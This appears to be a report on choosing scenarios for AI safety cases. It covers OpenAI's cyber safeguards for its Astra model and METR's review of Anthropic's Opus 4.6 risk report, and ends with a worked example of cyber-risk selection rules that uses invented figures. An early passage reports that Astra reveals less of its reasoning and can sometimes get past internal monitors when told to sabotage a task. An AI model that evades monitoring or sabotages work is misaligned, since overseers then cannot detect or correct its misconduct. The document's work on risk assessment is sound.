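OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits will also prevent some legitimate work by people trying to fix vulnerabilities. Defenders often write a small sample attack to check whether a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such attacks with the ordinary safeguards and 92% with the access meant for approved defenders.

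The safeguards against the model itself are the weaker part of the case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra reveals less in its written reasoning than its predecessor and can sometimes get past internal monitors when told to sabotage a task. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but ran out of time to test whether it would succeed while working as an agent. OpenAI replies that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than the previous model, which is evidence about what the model tends to do, but doesn't show that the monitors would catch it when it does break them.

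OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, using advice from an internal safety group and a fuller report that the company keeps private. Outsiders can check whether the safeguards address the scenarios OpenAI chose, but not how much risk OpenAI thought remained.

### METR's review of a case for low risk

OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a danger, but Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that it could. Its Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research because the model couldn't yet do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

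METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) graded the report's main claims separately on their reasoning, how clearly Anthropic presented its evidence, and whether METR agreed. METR calls an issue "significant" if it casts real doubt on a claim, and "critical" if it makes METR disagree with the report's main conclusion. It found no critical issues.

| Claim, in brief | Reasoning | Evidence presented | Does METR agree? |
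|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not graded | Yes |

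The survey asked employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen employees who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen that answer, yet Anthropic could not have called the risk very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%. Employees could also infer from the survey's title and wording that it was meant to rule out the danger.

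Five of the 16 initially gave a less sceptical answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR counted this as a significant issue in its original review. The grades in the table come from an updated version of the review, which assumes that Anthropic will correct the statement. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but warned that following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey.

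METR also objected to the choice of scenario. Anthropic had asked whether AI could take over research completely, but a threshold set at full automation would miss the case where AI runs all the experiments and people only choose the direction. Progress could still speed up enormously in that case, and the dangers Anthropic described could follow. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without giving an argument. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to justify it.

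METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. This record of public use didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. If METR had reviewed the report then, with only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

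Other reviewers could benefit from judging an argument separately from its conclusion, as METR does. A reviewer who asks only whether a model is safe may approve a bad argument because its conclusion happens to be right, and the developer may then use the same argument for a more capable model.

### When to reopen the selection

A developer should decide before release which events would make it look again at its scenarios, and who has to act on them. Otherwise each surprise will arrive when the company has customers to keep and a reason to explain it away. The cases so far suggest these:

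- Models reach the top of a test, as they did with capture-the-flag puzzles, so the test can no longer show that an ability is missing.
- Someone gets more out of the model than the evaluators did, through better tools, further training or a new way past its refusals.
- An incident, at any company, follows a path that isn't on the list or that the developer had set aside.
- A safeguard turns out not to have been running, as with Anthropic's biological filters.
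- A new model reveals less of its reasoning, so a monitor that worked on the previous one may miss more.
- The developer gives more people access, connects the model to new tools or publishes the weights, or a thief takes them.
- The developer rewords a threshold or a legislature changes which harms count, so a scenario that once fell outside may now belong on the list.
- A reviewer accepts the conclusion but rejects the argument for it.

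## A worked example: one release judged by five selection rules

A hypothetical developer is about to sell access to an AI model and has to decide which cyberattacks its safety case should cover. For each of four scenarios, its staff have estimated how many extra incidents the release would cause in a year and what each incident would cost, assuming no new safeguards. The figures in the table are made up.

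| Scenario | Extra incidents per year | Loss per incident | Expected loss per year | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass fraud by unskilled criminals | 200 | $0.5 million | $100 million | Account checks and fraud monitoring |
| Outage of a hospital network | 0.05 | $400 million | $20 million | Filters that block hacking requests |
| National payments outage | 0.002 | $20 billion | $40 million | Early access for payments companies, so they can fix weaknesses |
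| State attack using stolen weights | 0.00001 | $1 trillion | $10 million | Stronger security around the weights |

The expected losses add up to $170 million a year. In this simplified example, each safeguard protects against one scenario, and the developer buys it only if the developer's selection rule picks that scenario. Real safeguards overlap more. For example, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocks prohibited hacking requests as they arrive, gives vetted defenders wider access, and studies the hacking abilities of its most capable model before releasing it widely.

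### What each rule selects

| Rule | Scenarios selected | Safeguards bought | Expected loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case alone | State attack | Weight security | $10 million (6%) |
| Cut-off of one in 1,000 a year | Fraud, hospital, payments | Account checks, filters, early access | $160 million (94%) |
| Same cut-off, payments outage split into four | Fraud, hospital | Account checks, filters | $120 million (71%) |
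| Floor of $1 billion per incident | Payments, state attack | Early access, weight security | $50 million (29%) |
| Expected loss, with an uncertain frequency for the state attack | All four, state attack first | All four, weight security first | $261 million (100% of a larger total) |

A developer that planned only for the worst case would put all its effort into preventing theft of the weights and do nothing about fraud, which it expects 200 times a year. Worst-case planning is reasonable for deciding how well to guard the weights, but it is a poor basis for every other decision.

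The cut-off, by contrast, drops the state attack and keeps the other three scenarios. If the frequency estimate is right, the developer ignores only $10 million of the $170 million, so the rule looks almost harmless.

Suppose an analyst splits the payments outage into four equally likely variants, one for each part of the payments system that might fail. Each variant has a frequency of one in 2,000 a year, so the cut-off drops all four and the payments companies lose their early access to the model. Grouping the variants before applying the cut-off would avoid this.

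Analysts can have good reasons to split a scenario. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted attacks. They split ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, into one scenario for small companies and one for large ones, to see whether AI lets criminals attack bigger targets. A developer should combine the two ransomware scenarios before applying a cut-off to the list.

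The $1 billion floor, taken from California's law, excludes fraud because no single fraud comes close to that amount. Yet fraud causes the largest expected loss in the original table. This floor makes sense in a law about catastrophes, since banks and police already deal with fraud, but a developer that used it as its only rule would ignore most of the harm it expected to cause. A dollar floor also doesn't count patients who might die in a hospital outage. Murray and colleagues also measure harm only in dollars, for simplicity, though they acknowledge that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people.

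### When the frequency is uncertain

On the original figures, the state attack has the smallest expected loss. Suppose the developer then asks its experts how sure they are of the estimate of one in 100,000 a year. It turns out to be a compromise. They think there is a 90% chance that the true frequency is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is one in 1,000. The average is

0.9 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/9,900 a year

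Multiplying this probability by $1 trillion gives an expected loss of about $101 million a year, slightly more than the loss from fraud. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance the experts give to the attack being much more likely than they mostly believe.

The new ranking depends on the 10% chance the experts gave the higher frequency. If they had given it 1%, the expected loss would be about $11 million and the state attack would be last again. Probably no one can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance for an attack that has never happened. Using the experts' middle estimate of one in a million would avoid having to choose, but the expected loss would be only $1 million, about a hundredth of what their average estimate gives.

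The developer would still drop the state attack if it applied the cut-off to the average frequency. Under the American reactor guide's approach, it would instead use a pessimistic estimate with only a 5% chance of being too low. That estimate is one in 1,000, exactly equal to the cut-off, so the developer would keep the attack.

Murray and colleagues found a similar pattern in real estimates when they asked nine cybersecurity experts about ransomware attacks on small companies by criminals using AI. A few very high values pulled the average of the resulting loss estimates above at least three-quarters of them.

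The same effect can make a danger seem smaller. Murray and colleagues calculated that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the expected loss in two of their nine scenarios, one of which was espionage by a highly capable state. They had used a language model in place of human experts for most of their scenarios, and its output suggested that AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker. But its estimates also had narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which removed some of the very high losses and lowered the average. A developer that looked only at the totals could mistake this for evidence that AI makes espionage less harmful.

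### A network for AI-assisted phishing

Each frequency in the example is a single guess. A Bayesian network breaks such a guess into smaller ones. It is a diagram of variables, each with several possible states, joined by arrows which show that the state of one variable changes the probabilities of another. When somebody learns the state of one variable, Bayes' theorem gives new probabilities for the others.

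*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sketches such a network for phishing, which uses messages that seem to come from someone the recipient trusts. Its variables include how well AI writes, how believable the message is, who the attacker is, how well email filters work and how quickly defenders adapt. The outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

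A smaller network with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a company's filter stops 90% of phishing emails. If the attackers have a good AI model, 80% of their emails are convincing, compared with 30% if they don't. Employees open 20% of the convincing emails that reach them and 5% of the others. The chance that an employee opens any one email the attackers send is

with the model: 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 1.7%

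without it: 0.1 × (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.95%

The model adds 0.75 percentage points. But convincing emails may also be harder to filter. If 20% of them get through instead of 10%, the figures rise to 3.3% and 1.55%, and the model adds 1.75 points. An analyst who left out the arrow from how convincing an email is to how well the filter works would underestimate the model's contribution by more than half.

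We can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. Suppose half of all phishing emails come from attackers with the model, and an employee opens one. In the simpler version, there is a 64% chance that it came from an attacker with the model.

Jackson and colleagues suggest taking the numbers from tests of AI models, attempts to get past their safeguards, threat reports, records of past attacks and studies of how employees behave. They cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in emails that AI had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Emails from human experts did about as well as the AI's. In the same study, an AI model detected 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms, so better AI can change the variables for defence as well as attack.

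Their network is an illustration, and they say there is no standard way to turn a test score into a probability. It also stops when an employee opens an email, long before anyone loses money. Murray and colleagues go further and estimate the yearly loss with a product of four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For the invented fraud scenario, this might be

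400 × 5 × 0.1 × $0.5 million = $100 million

Breaking the figure down shows where a safeguard could help. Account checks might halve the number of attackers, and faster warnings to banks might halve the chance of success. If both worked, the loss would fall to $25 million.

To find what AI adds, Murray and colleagues estimate each factor without AI, then again for attackers whose AI can solve test problems of a given difficulty. For the one scenario that human experts assessed, each of the nine experts had to make about 50 estimates, then revise them after a discussion. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities and that defences stay as they are, so a developer would have to adjust the estimates for its own safeguards. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

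A developer could instead ask experts to estimate the yearly loss directly. That would be quicker, and the experts might account for effects that the four factors miss, such as more criminals turning to fraud once it becomes profitable. But a single figure wouldn't show which safeguard to buy or where two experts disagreed.

### Replacing the invented figures

The developer could find better evidence for the common harms than for the rare ones.

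| Scenario | Evidence that could replace the guess | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Bank and police records; accounts banned for misuse; trials with and without the model | Victims often don't report fraud, and records rarely show whether AI helped |
| Hospital outage | Past outages and their costs; tests of the model on similar networks | Few cases, with very different costs |
| Payments outage | Near misses; exercises by payments companies; structured expert estimates | Companies may keep near misses secret |
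| State attack | Attempted thefts; outside tests of the developer's security; intelligence assessments | No past case to check an estimate against |

Even the fraud data need care, because the developer has to decide whether one incident means one victim or one criminal campaign. Jackson and colleagues report that the FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and similar deception in 2024, with losses of over $70 million, or about $360 per complaint. A $0.5 million fraud therefore equals the losses from about 1,400 average complaints. The definition of an incident wouldn't change the expected loss, but it would change the frequency and the loss per incident, which the cut-off and the floor depend on.

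Developers' own records could improve the estimate of how many attackers there are. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse in the year to March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The developer can't put these numbers directly into its calculation, because Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to analyse and better detection may explain part of the rise. An account is also not the same as an attack, and the ratings measure how worrying the misuse was, not how likely it was to succeed.

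Different kinds of tests can inform the frequency and loss columns. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, uses hostile testing to estimate how bad a failure could get and ordinary performance tests to estimate how often failures happen. For this developer, a hostile test might show whether the model could help disrupt a whole payments system or only one bank, but it wouldn't show how many people would try.

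Separating AI's contribution from other factors will also get harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that public records of software flaws usually don't say whether AI was involved. As attackers come to use AI routinely, fewer recent attacks without it will be available for comparison. The developer may then have to run trials in which some people have the model and others don't.

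### A combined selection

None of the five rules is good enough alone, but the developer can combine parts of them. It first groups variants of the same event, so the payments outage counts once. It then keeps a scenario if any of these is true:

- The release would add at least $20 million a year in expected loss, averaged over the experts' uncertainty.
- There is a credible account of how one incident could cost at least $1 billion or kill more than 50 people.
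- The scenario depends on something the developer couldn't undo, such as theft of the weights.

Fraud stays on the list because it passes the expected-loss test, which the hospital outage also narrowly passes. The payments outage passes on expected loss and severity, and the state attack passes all three tests. The developer drops none of these four scenarios. On a list of several hundred, it would drop those that failed every test, but it should also limit the combined expected loss of the dropped scenarios to, say, $5 million a year.

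The developer can then use expected loss to compare most of the safeguards, but weight security is harder to judge this way. Suppose better security costs $30 million a year and halves the chance of a successful state attack. On the original estimate, it prevents $5 million of expected loss a year, so it isn't worth buying. It is worth buying if the developer uses the uncertain estimate, which puts the prevented loss at about $50 million a year.

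With a fixed security requirement, this decision doesn't depend on whether the experts say 1% or 10%. Using one alongside expected loss follows the advice of Touzet and colleagues, but it can cost more than the expected loss it prevents. If the attack's true frequency is one in a million, the developer pays $30 million a year to prevent an expected loss of $0.5 million. The developer should state this in the safety case and explain that it is paying to reduce the chance of an irreversible loss.

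### The justification in the safety case

Touzet and colleagues argue that a risk model should supply evidence for a safety case, and that a safety case can't take the place of a risk model. For the invented release, the part of the case that justifies the selection might read as follows:

> This case supports selling monitored access to the model while all four safeguards are working, but not publishing the weights. It covers fraud because the release could add $100 million a year in losses, although no single fraud would be large. It covers a hospital outage because patients could die, and a payments outage because one incident could cost $20 billion. The payments outage has four variants, which count as one scenario. The case also covers a state attack using stolen weights, because the developer could not recall them. Because expert estimates of the frequency of such an attack range from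 one in a million to one in 1,000 a year, the developer has set a fixed security standard, meant to stop routine operations by leading state agencies. A top-priority operation would probably succeed. If each safeguard halves the loss it addresses, expected losses of about $130 million a year will remain, and this is a minimum because it includes only the scenarios on the list. An appendix records every scenario the developer dropped, and why. The developer will reopen this selection if it links more than 100 frauds a year to the model, detects an attempt to steal the weights, or finds that a safeguard was not running.

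The $130 million can help the developer compare safeguards, but because it is a minimum, a regulator can't use it to show that the total risk is below a limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that models built from a chosen set of scenarios may give only a lower bound on the risk, whereas setting thresholds or showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound. It also notes that nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient.

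A reviewer should question the assumption that every safeguard halves the loss it targets. If the new security made no difference to a state attack, losses of about $181 million a year would remain. The reviewer should also notice that the developer never claims in the justification that $130 million is acceptable. To argue that, the developer would have to set out the model's benefits and explain who had agreed to bear the losses.
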